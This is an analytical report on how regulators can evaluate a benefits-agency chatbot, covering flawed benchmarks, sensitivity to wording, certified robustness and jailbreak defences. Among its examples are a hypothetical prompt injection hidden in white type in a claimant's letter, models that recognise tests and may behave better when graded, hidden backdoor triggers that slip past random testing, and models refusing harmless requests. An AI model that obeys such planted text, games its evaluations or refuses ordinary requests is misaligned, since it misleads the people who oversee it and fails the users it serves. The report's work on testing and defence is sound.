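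OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and the leading scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Reviewers working with AI agents marked 200 problems as broken, and a separate group of engineers marked 249. They disagreed most over tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, which the first group found in 4.1% of the problems and the second in 9.4%.

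These are programming problems, which a computer can mark by running the code. An answer key for sickness-benefit questions would be even harder to get right, because it depends on lawyers' judgement.

### Changes in wording

Levy and Perl write that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20% after small changes in syntax. The figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much models' average safety scores varied with wording, rather than how often the models switched. The study used software to produce 20 versions of each of 160 harmful requests, varying details such as capital letters, punctuation and the opening sentence. It tested 11 small and medium-sized open models, and another model judged whether each reply was a proper refusal. Each model received an average safety score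 for each version of the wording. For most models the highest and lowest of the 20 scores were at least 5 points apart, and for Mixtral 8x7B they were 20 points apart.

The 5–20% is a spread between average scores, not the share of requests whose outcome flipped. That share could be larger, because in an average, a request that flips to refusal cancels out one that flips to compliance. Some of the spread could also be chance, since the best and worst of 20 scores will differ somewhat whenever a model's answers vary from run to run.

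In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each written in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Repeating the original form five times produced no new unsafe answers in the two models they checked, so randomness in the replies does not explain the result. Of 250 harmless requests rewritten in the same way, 6–18% went from answered to refused.

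Averages were much steadier than individual answers. Across the five models, the mean rate of unsafe answers stayed between 8% and 13% whichever form Zhou and colleagues used, and no form was the most dangerous for every model. A claim about average accuracy can remain true when a change of wording reverses many individual answers, although some models' averages did change. GPT-4o-mini gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the requests in English and 13.5% in Chinese. A claim that the chatbot will treat a particular question correctly however a case handler phrases it is a robustness claim, and testing one wording per question provides almost no evidence for it.

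### Right on average and right every time

Two chatbots can both be 90% accurate even if one always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong and the other gets every question wrong one time in ten. If four case handlers ask the same question, all four get a correct answer 90% of the time from the first chatbot but only 66% of the time (0.9^4) from the second. An ordinary accuracy score does not measure this difference, but with the second chatbot, claimants in identical circumstances could get different decisions. The second chatbot's errors are easier to catch, however, because asking again will often give a different answer.

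Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple formatting rule. The questions form 136 families of four, with the same task and different details. Each model answered every question six times. If c_j of the six answers to question j are right, the family's score is

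C(c₁, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₂, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₃, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₄, 4)/C(6, 4),

which estimates the probability that 16 answers, four to each question, are all correct. The measure is severe. With one wrong answer among the 24, the family's score falls from 1 to 1/3.

The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter consistency measure. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind on consistency (63.0% against 92.4%). Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that the model would fail the others. A single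 correct answer about self-employment is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot will handle the next claimant's slightly different case.

These percentages do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had got it wrong, which makes the set harder for models than everyday questions of the same kind. Misread images also account for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the best nine models scored 83–97% for consistency, and that range is more relevant to the benefits chatbot. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly.

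### Right answers that do not depend on the rule

A benchmark can also have sound questions and a correct answer key but measure something other than its name suggests, which is called a failure of construct validity. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found a case close to that of the benefits chatbot. They gave models a rule and a description of a situation, and asked whether the situation complied. The nearly 4,000 cases covered 20 fields, including data protection, money laundering, Reddit's content policy and the AI Act itself. Four general-purpose models were right in 90–92% of the cases.

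Deleting the rule and asking again changed only 5–8% of the verdicts. Accuracy stayed within four points of its earlier level, and for two of the models it rose slightly. Replacing the rule with one from a different field changed 8–12% of the verdicts. A fifth model, built to screen unsafe content and adapted for this task, answered "compliant" almost every time and was right in 51% of the cases.

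The most likely explanation is that most of the descriptions give the answer away. A reader who learns that a company sold its customers' medical records without asking can guess the verdict without seeing the statute. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where a model was right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, and swapping the rule changed 73–78% of those verdicts. They conclude that models follow the rule closely where it matters. The evidence for this is weak, because they calculate that 67–72% of the verdicts would have changed even if the answers before and after the swap had been unrelated.

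The experiment has limits. The standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so it may sometimes have lacked the deciding clause from the start. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models probably have. On a set of contract questions in which the text and the verdict were more tightly linked, this model changed its verdict in 32% of the tests, about four times as often as on the main set.

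The risk for the agency is that a chatbot that answers from what it learned in training would keep giving outdated answers after the law changed, even if the firm updated the legal text it gives the chatbot. An authority can test for this with a few dozen questions and a copy of the system, without access to the weights. It edits a rule in that text, for example by changing a three-week deadline to five weeks, and checks whether the answers change to match.

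Models can also recognise tests. Exam questions tend to be tidier than real ones, and a model that detects the difference could behave better in tests than in use. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test conditions. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the programming problem with the remembered parameter, which OpenAI published, includes the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This is modest evidence, because it shows that the model predicted that its work would be graded, but not that it would have worked differently otherwise. If a model does change its behaviour, more test questions of the same kind will not reveal it, so the questions have to look like real ones.

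### The model and the product

The benchmark scores that developers publish usually describe a model under laboratory conditions. Kelly and colleagues, for example, tested models without standing instructions, search or other tools. A finished product also has settings that the customer may never see, such as how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on their consistency measure at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting. A firm that chose the cheaper, low-effort setting for its chatbot could not rely on the higher figure.

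The gap between model and product became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots and search tools tested on questions about the midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

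According to McQue's NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface rather than the public chatbot. The nonprofit responded that it got comparable results on the web version. If the nonprofit is right, missing safeguards do not explain Claude's errors.

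Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that companies raised the same objection to an earlier test. Anthropic said then that its election safeguards would come to the Claude chatbot first, and perhaps to the developer interface later.

The developer interface matters for the benefits agency because a software firm that builds on another company's model normally connects through it. The firm's product may therefore lack protections that the model's developer has added to its own chatbot, and a test of the public chatbot would then make the product look better than it is. Both versions of the model are equally real, so a test report should name the interface, the date and the settings.

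The date of a test matters because products change without the customer doing anything. CyberScoop reported that between two rounds of one election study, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election queries in private browsing mode and showed only links. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but by the time of the main test Google had retired that model and was answering requests for it with Gemini 3.6 Flash.

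The voting tests also show how much a score depends on the marking rule. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that 29% of answers to its general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. That is about twice the nonprofit's 13.9%, but 16% of the answers were only incomplete or unclear, and 12% were inaccurate or outdated. ISD counted all of that 12% as potentially misleading, whereas well under half of the wrong or outdated answers in the nonprofit's test could mislead a voter. The two groups used different questions and chatbots, so the similarity between 12% and 13.9% may be partly a coincidence. Still, counting incomplete answers as failures can account for most of the difference between 29% and 13.9%.

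Gardner also reports that when the nonprofit asked the same voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the replies were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% in English.

### Scores labelled with legal requirements

Several groups have tried to organise benchmarks by the requirements of the AI Act. The best known early attempt, COMPL-AI (2024), came from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. It translated the Act's principles into 18 technical requirements and attached public benchmarks to 12 of them. The other six, such as explainability, have no benchmark score. Its makers said that COMPL-AI was not official software for auditing legal compliance.

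*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard built on this scheme at the French bank BNP Paribas so that staff who are not engineers can run the benchmarks and read the results. A reviewer can click on a score to see which tests produced it and read one of the model's answers. The exported file names the run it came from. These features make a score easier to check than a figure in a slide presentation.

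They do not turn the score into a measure of what its label says. Quériaux and colleagues ran four small open models through five of the requirements. All four got a perfect 1.000 for robustness, because the intended test could not run on the bank's set-up and a simpler substitute passed every model. All four also got 0.728 for privacy, because that test scans a collection of invented banking documents and never queries the model. Both scores go into an overall "Trust Factor" out of 100. The calculation for Llama 3.1 8B runs as follows:

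| Component | Weight | Score | Points | Did the score vary between models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber resilience | 35% | 0.375 | 13.1 | Yes |
| Toxicity | 25% | 0.750 | 18.8 | Yes |
| Privacy | 20% | 0.728 | 14.6 | No |
| Robustness | 20% | 1.000 | 20.0 | No |
| Trust Factor | 100% | | 66.4 | |

More than half of the model's points, 34.6 of 66.4, come from the two components that were the same for every model. Any model tested on this set-up would start with those 34.6 points, and the dashboard's middle band begins at 40.

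Quériaux and colleagues disclose all of this, and the dashboard marks the robustness score as a substitute. They added the mark after a reviewer at the bank mistook an unmarked substitute for the real test. They also call the scores "technical proxies", not legal conclusions. In a trial, ten members of staff correctly answered 42 of 60 factual questions about an evaluation with the dashboard and 27 of 60 with the raw files. But nine of the ten were AI researchers, everybody used the raw files first, and participants were worse at counting how many benchmarks had been run with the dashboard than with the raw files.

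A score from either tool can support a claim that this version of the model got this result on this public data set on this date, or a comparison with another model tested with the same tool. It provides little evidence about whether the benefits chatbot has the "appropriate" accuracy that Article 15 requires, because the public data sets contain no sickness-benefit cases and the tools test the model without the firm's legal texts and filters. Some of the data sets have also been public since 2021, so a recent model may well have been trained on the questions.

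### What a benchmark can still support

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude from such problems that regulators should not rely on benchmarks at all. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. Physics explains how speed affects the damage, so we can infer that a car that withstands a collision at 100 km/h will withstand one at 50. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a language model fail, so a good result under one set of conditions does not guarantee a good result under another.

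This argument is a strong objection to extrapolation but a weak one to sampling. Pollsters can estimate well how a whole electorate will vote from a random sample of voters, without a theory of why each person votes as they do. Similarly, an estimate from randomly chosen real questions is valid whatever happens inside the network, as long as conditions stay the same. Stanovsky and colleagues themselves propose that high-risk systems have a human in the loop and audits based on real outputs, and such audits would be a form of sampling.

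Benchmarks also remain useful for tasks that do not require inferring deployed behaviour from scores, such as comparing models. When two models are tested on the same flawed benchmark, many of the flaws affect both. In the results of Kelly and colleagues, ranking the 18 models by single tries gives nearly the same order as ranking them by consistency, even though the scores are very different. Contamination is the main threat to such comparisons, because one developer may have trained on the questions and another may not.

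Another purpose of testing is to find faults, which the firm can do much faster with a set of deliberately difficult questions about self-employment than with a random sample, in which such questions are rare. The failure rate on that set differs from the failure rate in use, but this doesn't matter for finding faults.

A benchmark can also refute a claim. If the firm says that its chatbot never misstates a deadline, one confirmed misstatement proves the claim false, wherever the question came from. A claim about a rate is harder to refute. Ten failures on difficult questions do not contradict "95% accurate in use", because users may rarely ask such questions. For a regulator, a poor result on a sound benchmark is therefore a much stronger reason to ask for more evidence than a good result is to stop asking.

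The benchmark itself also needs inspection. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, notes that the AI Act relies on benchmarks in several key provisions, and argues that benchmarks should be subject to the same demands for transparency and fairness as the models they evaluate.

### Sampling from real use

Test results support conclusions about use when the test questions are a fresh random sample from the operating distribution and the tested system is the installed one. For the benefits chatbot, someone independent of the firm would draw questions from the log of case handlers' recent queries, keep the spelling mistakes and half-pasted letters, and put the questions to the installed system. Lawyers would mark the answers against the law in force that day. The question gap and the product gap would then be close to zero, and the binomial interval would apply to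 the quantity the agency cares about. The firm must not see the questions in advance, and nobody should publish them afterwards if they are to be reused.

No such log exists before the chatbot goes into service. The agency could run a pilot in which case handlers check every answer, or use questions they have previously sent to its legal department. Both only approximate real use, because people phrase a question differently for a colleague and for a machine, and adapt again once they learn what the machine is good at. The log will contain medical details, so an authority may have to mark the answers on the agency's premises, or remove identifying facts and accept that the questions become slightly artificial.

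A cheaper method is to reweight an existing test. The earlier scores were 98% on deadline questions and 70% on self-employment questions. If 60% of real questions are about deadlines and 40% are about self-employment, the estimated score is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70%, or about 87%. This corrects the proportions but assumes that the test questions in each category are as difficult as the real ones, which is probably not true of questions from a training manual.

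Levy and Perl point out that any such estimate stops being valid once real use differs materially from the tested conditions. One way to detect this is to keep sampling the chatbot's answers. Suppose the agency marks 300 random answers every quarter and investigates if 25 or more are wrong. If accuracy remains at 95%, the agency will investigate unnecessarily in about 1% of quarters. If accuracy falls to 90%, the agency will detect the fall within the quarter about 85% of the time. A fall to 93% would trigger an investigation only about one time in five, so the agency would need larger samples or combined results from several quarters to detect a change of that size reliably.

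## What robustness means for text and which guarantees exist

Testing the benefits chatbot on a random sample of case handlers' questions can show how often it is right, but not whether a claimant would have got the same answer if the case handler had mistyped a word or put the facts in a different order. Robustness is the chatbot's ability to give the same answer despite such changes, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure or guarantee it.

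### Robust in what respect, and against what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. Anyone who claims a system is robust must specify which behaviour should stay stable, which changes the system must withstand, and where people will use it. Common definitions leave this open. One requires that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, but doesn't define "small" or specify which part of the output matters. European standards bodies have adopted a technical report that, according to the paper, defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do.

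The wording of the benefits chatbot's answers can vary, but its conclusions on eligibility and deadlines should not. A question can change in single characters (typing errors), words (synonyms) or whole sentences (paraphrases). The setting matters because case handlers paste in claimants' letters, so part of the input comes from people with an interest in the outcome. A robustness claim also needs to state how often a conclusion may change. One changed conclusion in a hundred may be acceptable if a lawyer checks every answer, but not if nobody does.

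The biggest difference is between random changes and changes that an adversary chooses. Let B(x) be the perturbation set of a question x, meaning all the changed versions that the claim covers. A claim about random changes has the form

Pr[ O(x′, M(x′)) = 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ, for a random x′ from B(x),

where δ is the tolerated failure rate. A claim about an adversary is much stronger:

O(x′, M(x′)) = 1 for every x′ in B(x).

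The oracle O marks the answer to the changed question, so a change of meaning can change the right answer too.

Even a perturbation set built from a few synonyms per word is enormous. If a question has 20 words and each has five synonyms, there are six choices for each word and 6^20 versions of the question, or about 3.7 million billion. Testing a million versions a second would take 116 years. Suppose the chatbot gets 1,000 of these versions wrong. A random version then fails with a probability of less than one in a million million. For any practical purpose the chatbot is robust to random changes, but not to an adversary, who may find one of the 1,000 quite quickly by searching cleverly.

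Article 15 of the AI Act makes roughly the same distinction, treating deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. A provider who declares a "robustness level" based on typing errors may therefore meet the legal definition of robustness without testing for deliberate attacks, which the engineering definition also includes. Nolte and colleagues consider the split artificial, because the EU's Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity to cover both accidental and deliberate causes, and a certificate under that act can count towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

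### Estimating the effect of random changes

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), the tool behind the certification proposal by Levy and Perl, deals only with random changes. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed it for networks that classify images. Counting failures directly takes too many tests when failures are rare, so RoMA also uses the near misses. It works as follows:

1. Take one input and generate, say, 1,000 random variations of it, none of which differs from the original by more than a set amount.
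2. Run the network on each variation. A classifier gives every possible label a confidence score, and the scores add up to 1. Record the highest score that any wrong label gets.
3. Use the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).
4. If they do not, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score s with (s^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln s if λ = 0. Software picks the λ that brings the scores closest to a bell curve. Test again, and stop with the output "Fail" if the scores still do not fit.
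5. Choose a threshold c, the confidence at which a wrong label counts as a failure, and transform it in the same way if necessary. Compute z = (c − mean)/(standard deviation). The normal distribution then gives the probability that a new variation exceeds the threshold.

In Levy and Katz's example, the scores for one image have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. With a threshold of 0.6, z is about 1.71, and a random variation fails a little over 4% of the time. RoMA does not count a wrong label given with 55% confidence as a failure. Levy and Katz justify this by saying that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. That may be reasonable for an aircraft, but a chatbot that gives no such warning would need a stricter definition.

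The scores followed a normal distribution for only 13% of the 10,000 test images. With the Box–Cox transformation, RoMA produced a result for 82% of the images in one experiment and 90% in another. Passing the normality test means only that 1,000 scores gave no strong evidence against a normal distribution, so it does not guarantee that the results are sound, although Levy and Katz say it does. A failure rate of 10^-9 corresponds to a z of 6, and a sample of 1,000 will almost never contain a score six standard deviations from the mean. The estimate therefore depends on the shape of the curve in a region without data. Confidence scores also cannot exceed 1, whereas a normal distribution has no upper limit, so the fit is never exact.

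A second tool, gRoMA, extends the method from one input to a whole category, such as pictures of ships. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) drew 100 pictures per category, ran RoMA on those the network classified correctly, and averaged the scores. Because misclassified pictures are left out, the result measures stability, not accuracy. For a network with about 800,000 parameters, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The aeroplane pictures all showed one type of Airbus, which probably raised their average.

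These averages have an error margin of five percentage points, so 99.52% is compatible with a true score of 94.5%. The margin also depends on the bell curve, because Hoeffding's inequality requires limits between which every score must lie, and Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz used five standard deviations on either side of the mean. The only limits certain to hold are 0 and 1. With those limits and 100 pictures, the inequality guarantees only that the chance of the average overstating the true score by five points or more is at most 61%.

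*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with a program that computes the exact share of failing inputs. On six small artificial networks, the two agreed to within one percentage point. According to the published results, the exact program ran out of time on the collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons, so no comparison was possible there, although Levy and Perl describe the agreement as being on those networks. The six networks failed on between 11% and 95% of inputs, and at such rates simply counting failures works too. RoMA overstated the robustness of four of them, in one case giving a failure rate of 9.6% instead of the true 10.6%. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for ranking networks, but it is ten times as large as a failure limit of one in a thousand.

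The same study applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, both trained to label sentences as positive or negative. In each sentence, Levy, Ashrov and Katz replaced random words with words that a word-similarity model placed close to them. The better version kept the right label for 97.18% of the changed sentences, and its scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of the sentences. Word-similarity models often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, so some of the changed sentences may have deserved a different label.

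Typing errors caused more trouble. When Levy, Ashrov and Katz replaced single characters, the scores failed the normality test even after the transformation. This voids the formal guarantee, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. The robustness estimate for the better version was still close, at 94.44% from 500 sentences with 500 errors each, compared with 94.61% from testing every possible single-character replacement in all 1,821 sentences. With a failure rate above 5%, however, simply counting failures in the same sample would probably have come just as close. The result provides no evidence about rare failures, which are the reason for using RoMA.

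A chatbot poses a more basic problem, because RoMA needs a confidence score for each wrong answer. A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, not for whether an answer is right. "You qualify" and "Yes, the claimant is entitled" mean the same thing but begin with different fragments, and two answers with opposite conclusions can begin with the same one. Levy, Ashrov and Katz apply RoMA only to language models that act as classifiers.

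The firm could make the chatbot answer "yes" or "no" and read off the two probabilities, if the model's developer provides them. That would test a different product from the one that writes explanations. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the final probability also depends on what it happened to write. Another model could score the free-text answers, but RoMA would then measure the chatbot and the scoring model together. For random changes to free text, the authority is better off counting failures and computing a binomial interval, even though this cannot certify very low failure rates.

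### A vote over noisy copies

To give a guarantee against an adversary, a method has to cover every version in the perturbation set without testing each one. Randomized smoothing does this by changing the system so that it runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a well-known version for images that adds random noise to the pixels. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that such noise has no clear equivalent in text. Words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Methods for text instead delete, hide or replace words.

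With deletion, the proof is short. Suppose a classifier sorts benefit questions into "eligible" and "not eligible". The smoothed system deletes each word of each copy with probability ψ and takes a majority vote. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a random copy. An attacker now replaces r words of the question. Compare the original and the attacked question under the same random deletions. If the deletions remove all r replaced words, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. This happens with probability ψ^r, so the attack can change at most a share 1 − ψ^r of the votes. The majority stays the same as long as

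p − (1 − ψ^r) > 1/2.

The largest r that meets this condition is the certified radius. If ψ is 0.9 and p is 0.95, the radius is five words, and the guarantee covers every choice of five replacements. Since p is unknown, the method runs a few thousand copies and uses the lower end of a binomial interval for p, so the guarantee for each question holds with a stated confidence.

Even if every vote agrees (p = 1), the formula gives a radius of zero unless ψ is greater than 1/2. To certify a change of one word, the method therefore has to delete more than half of the text in a typical copy, and the classifier must still get the answer right. In a long film review, the writer usually expresses the same opinion many times, so a fraction of the words may be enough. But the answer to a question about sickness benefit can depend on one date or on the word "self-employed", which would be missing from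 most copies.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore deletes a larger share of a long text than of a short one. Its guarantee covers edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Huang and colleagues tested it on review ratings, spam and unreliable news with RoBERTa, a classifier-type language model from 2019, tiny by current standards. Each input took 5,000 runs of the model, 1,000 to find the answer and 4,000 to certify it. The average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two points.

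They also report that the median number of texts within the certified radius grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which can mean only about five more substitutions. In a text of 200 fragments with a vocabulary of 50,000, each additional substitution multiplies the number of possible texts by one million to ten million.

A more serious limitation, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge, is that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning. Adding "not" to "the claimant is self-employed" is one edit, and it may reverse the right answer. A certificate with a radius of one would guarantee that the system gives the same answer to both questions, so if the right answer does reverse, the system is certain to get one of them wrong. A case handler who rewords the question may also change 15 words without changing the meaning, and a certificate with a radius of five would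 not cover that change.

### Smoothing a commercial chatbot

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, certified answers from GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, through its developer interface alone. Their method hides random words and fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, so that the model gets complete sentences. If it keeps s of a text's n words and an attacker substitutes d words, each answer's share of the vote changes by at most γΔ, where

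Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s).

The result cannot change if the winner leads every other answer by more than 2γΔ. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, represents how stable the answers are when the gaps are filled, and only γ = 1 requires no assumption about that stability. With γ = 1 and 5 of 20 words kept, certifying one substitution requires a lead of more than 50 percentage points, certifying two requires more than 89, and three cannot be certified with any lead.

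With 1,000 altered copies per input, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for sentences from a sentiment test, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. These figures count words in a shortened text, because before certifying, the method has a language model rank the words by importance and drops the less important ones. But an attacker edits the full text, which could change which words are kept.

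The proof also seems to have gaps. It assumes that the original and the attacked text produce identical copies whenever the changed words are among the hidden ones. That holds if the replacements depend only on the visible words, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. The proof covers a vote over all the copies, whereas the full method first groups the copies by meaning and discards those outside the largest group. Unless the synonym replacement and the grouping can be justified in some other way, the radii are better treated as estimates than as guarantees. A regulator that receives a "certified" figure should have someone compare the proof with the program that produced the figure.

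In separate tests with Vicuna, a small open model, two automatic attack programs still changed 27–41% of the smoothed system's answers. These results are consistent with the certificates, since an attack can change more words than the radius covers, but they show that a radius of one or two words gives little protection.

All of these guarantees apply to the smoothed system, not to the model inside it. Smoothing takes 1,000 queries per question, which would cost ten euros at one cent per answer. If the benefits agency finds this too slow and runs the bare model instead, the certificate doesn't cover the answers its case handlers see. The vote also requires a fixed list of answers, because written explanations are rarely identical. The firm would need another program to sort the explanations into "eligible" and "not eligible", and the certificate would then cover the sorted verdicts but not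 the explanations.

A stable answer can be wrong, and a certified radius applies to only one question. To make a claim about case handlers' questions in general, the authority would draw a random sample of them and count the answers that are both correct and certified to the required radius. A binomial confidence interval for the share of such answers would certify robustness, but only to the chosen kind of edit.

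### Smoothing against jailbreaks

The SmoothLLM defence applies the same idea to jailbreaks. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses, because the strange strings in many automated attacks stop working after small changes. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. In tests with two kinds of attack, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero at some point. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε.

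The new assumption is more believable, but ε comes from experiments with known attacks. If random changes disable an attack in 80% of copies, a majority vote among 11 copies resists it 98.8% of the time. Against a new attack that the changes disable in only 40% of copies, the same system succeeds 25% of the time. The calculation is correct in both cases, but a certificate based on the first attack would overstate the system's safety against the second. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general theoretically and presents a method that works on closed models through queries alone. A regulator should ask whether any such guarantee holds for all attacks of a certain size or only for attacks that behave like those in the experiments.

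### Erase-and-check

An older guarantee holds for all attacks up to a certain size. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) starts from a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. An attacker takes a harmful prompt P and adds up to d fragments at the end to fool the filter. The paper's procedure, erase-and-check, removes the last fragment, then the last two, and so on up to d, and runs the filter on the whole prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure labels the prompt as harmful.

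The proof takes one step. Whatever the attacker added, one of the shortened versions is exactly P. If the filter flags P, the procedure flags the attacked prompt. Hence

Pr[erase-and-check flags P + a] ≥ Pr[the filter flags P], for every addition a of at most d fragments.

The certified rate equals the filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful prompts, so computing it doesn't require simulating an attack. With Llama 2, a 2023 chatbot model, as the filter, the rate was 92% on 520 prompts. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose, it was 100% on 120 prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 97% to 100% for prompts of the same kind.

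Smoothing would give a weaker guarantee here because it needs a majority. Kumar and colleagues show that a vote over the same shortened versions could certify additions of at most d/2 fragments. Erase-and-check flags a prompt if even one version is judged harmful, and it can use this rule because it gives no guarantee for safe prompts. A filter that blocked every prompt would have a certified rate of 100%, so the certified rate is informative only alongside the false alarm rate. For additions of up to 20 fragments at the end of a prompt, the false alarm rate was about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT.

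The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may add text. For an incoming prompt of 100 fragments, of which up to 20 may be the attacker's, it is:

| Where the attacker can add fragments | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered throughout | About 7 × 10^20 |

On prompts averaging about 14 fragments, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds to cover blocks of up to 30 fragments and 28 seconds to cover six scattered ones. More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. When Kumar and colleagues checked only a random 30% of the shortened versions, they caught more than 90% of the attacks from one well-known program. This is faster but has no guarantee, because it may skip the version with the attack text removed.

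The certificate covers the filter's verdict on a request, not the truth of any answer. It also covers only added text, so it does not apply if an attacker rephrases the harmful request. It would not protect the benefits agency if a claimant's letter included a sentence in white type instructing the chatbot to confirm eligibility. The proof assumes that the original request is harmful, but here the case handler's question is harmless and the added text is the attack. Erasing that text leaves a prompt that the filter rightly passes.

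### What sampling can establish for free text

None of these methods certifies that the benefits chatbot's written answers remain correct under every reasonable rewording. The authority can still measure robustness to random changes. It would draw 300 real questions and have a program make a random change to each, such as one typing error, with each kind of error occurring as often as it does in the agency's own log. The chatbot would answer both versions, and lawyers would mark the answers without knowing which version each one was for.

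Suppose 12 answers go from right to wrong. The interval for that share is about 2–7%. The typing errors may not have caused all 12 changes, because the chatbot's answers vary anyway. The authority should therefore also ask it the original questions again and count how many answers go from right to wrong. The result supports a claim only about typing errors at this frequency. Paraphrases and reordered facts need separate tests.

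If a model correctly answers 20 random variations of a question, its failure rate on such variations could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Attack programs find weak points faster than random sampling does, but a failed search is little evidence of robustness because a better program may later succeed.

Sampling also cannot rule out a rare hidden trigger. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains one particular phrase will pass practically every random test, because random inputs rarely contain that phrase. An authority would need to examine the network itself to rule out such a trigger.

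## What can be proved from a model's weights

With white-box access, an authority can compute what a network does for a whole set of inputs, including ones nobody would think of testing. In deterministic verification, a program calculates limits on the values in each layer of the network, through to the output, that hold for every input in the set. If these limits show that the right answer always scores higher than every other answer, no input in the set can change the result. Unlike a confidence interval or a randomized smoothing certificate, this kind of proof doesn't carry a small chance of error from sampling.

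### Bounds for a network of two neurons

Suppose a tiny network reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answers "eligible" if its output m is positive. It has two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and m = h₁ − h₂.

The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, m is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the answer is "eligible". Now let each input change by up to 0.2:

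1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and so does h₁.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and so does h₂.
3. m is therefore at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and at most 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8.

The lower limit is positive, so three lines of arithmetic have settled the answer for infinitely many inputs.

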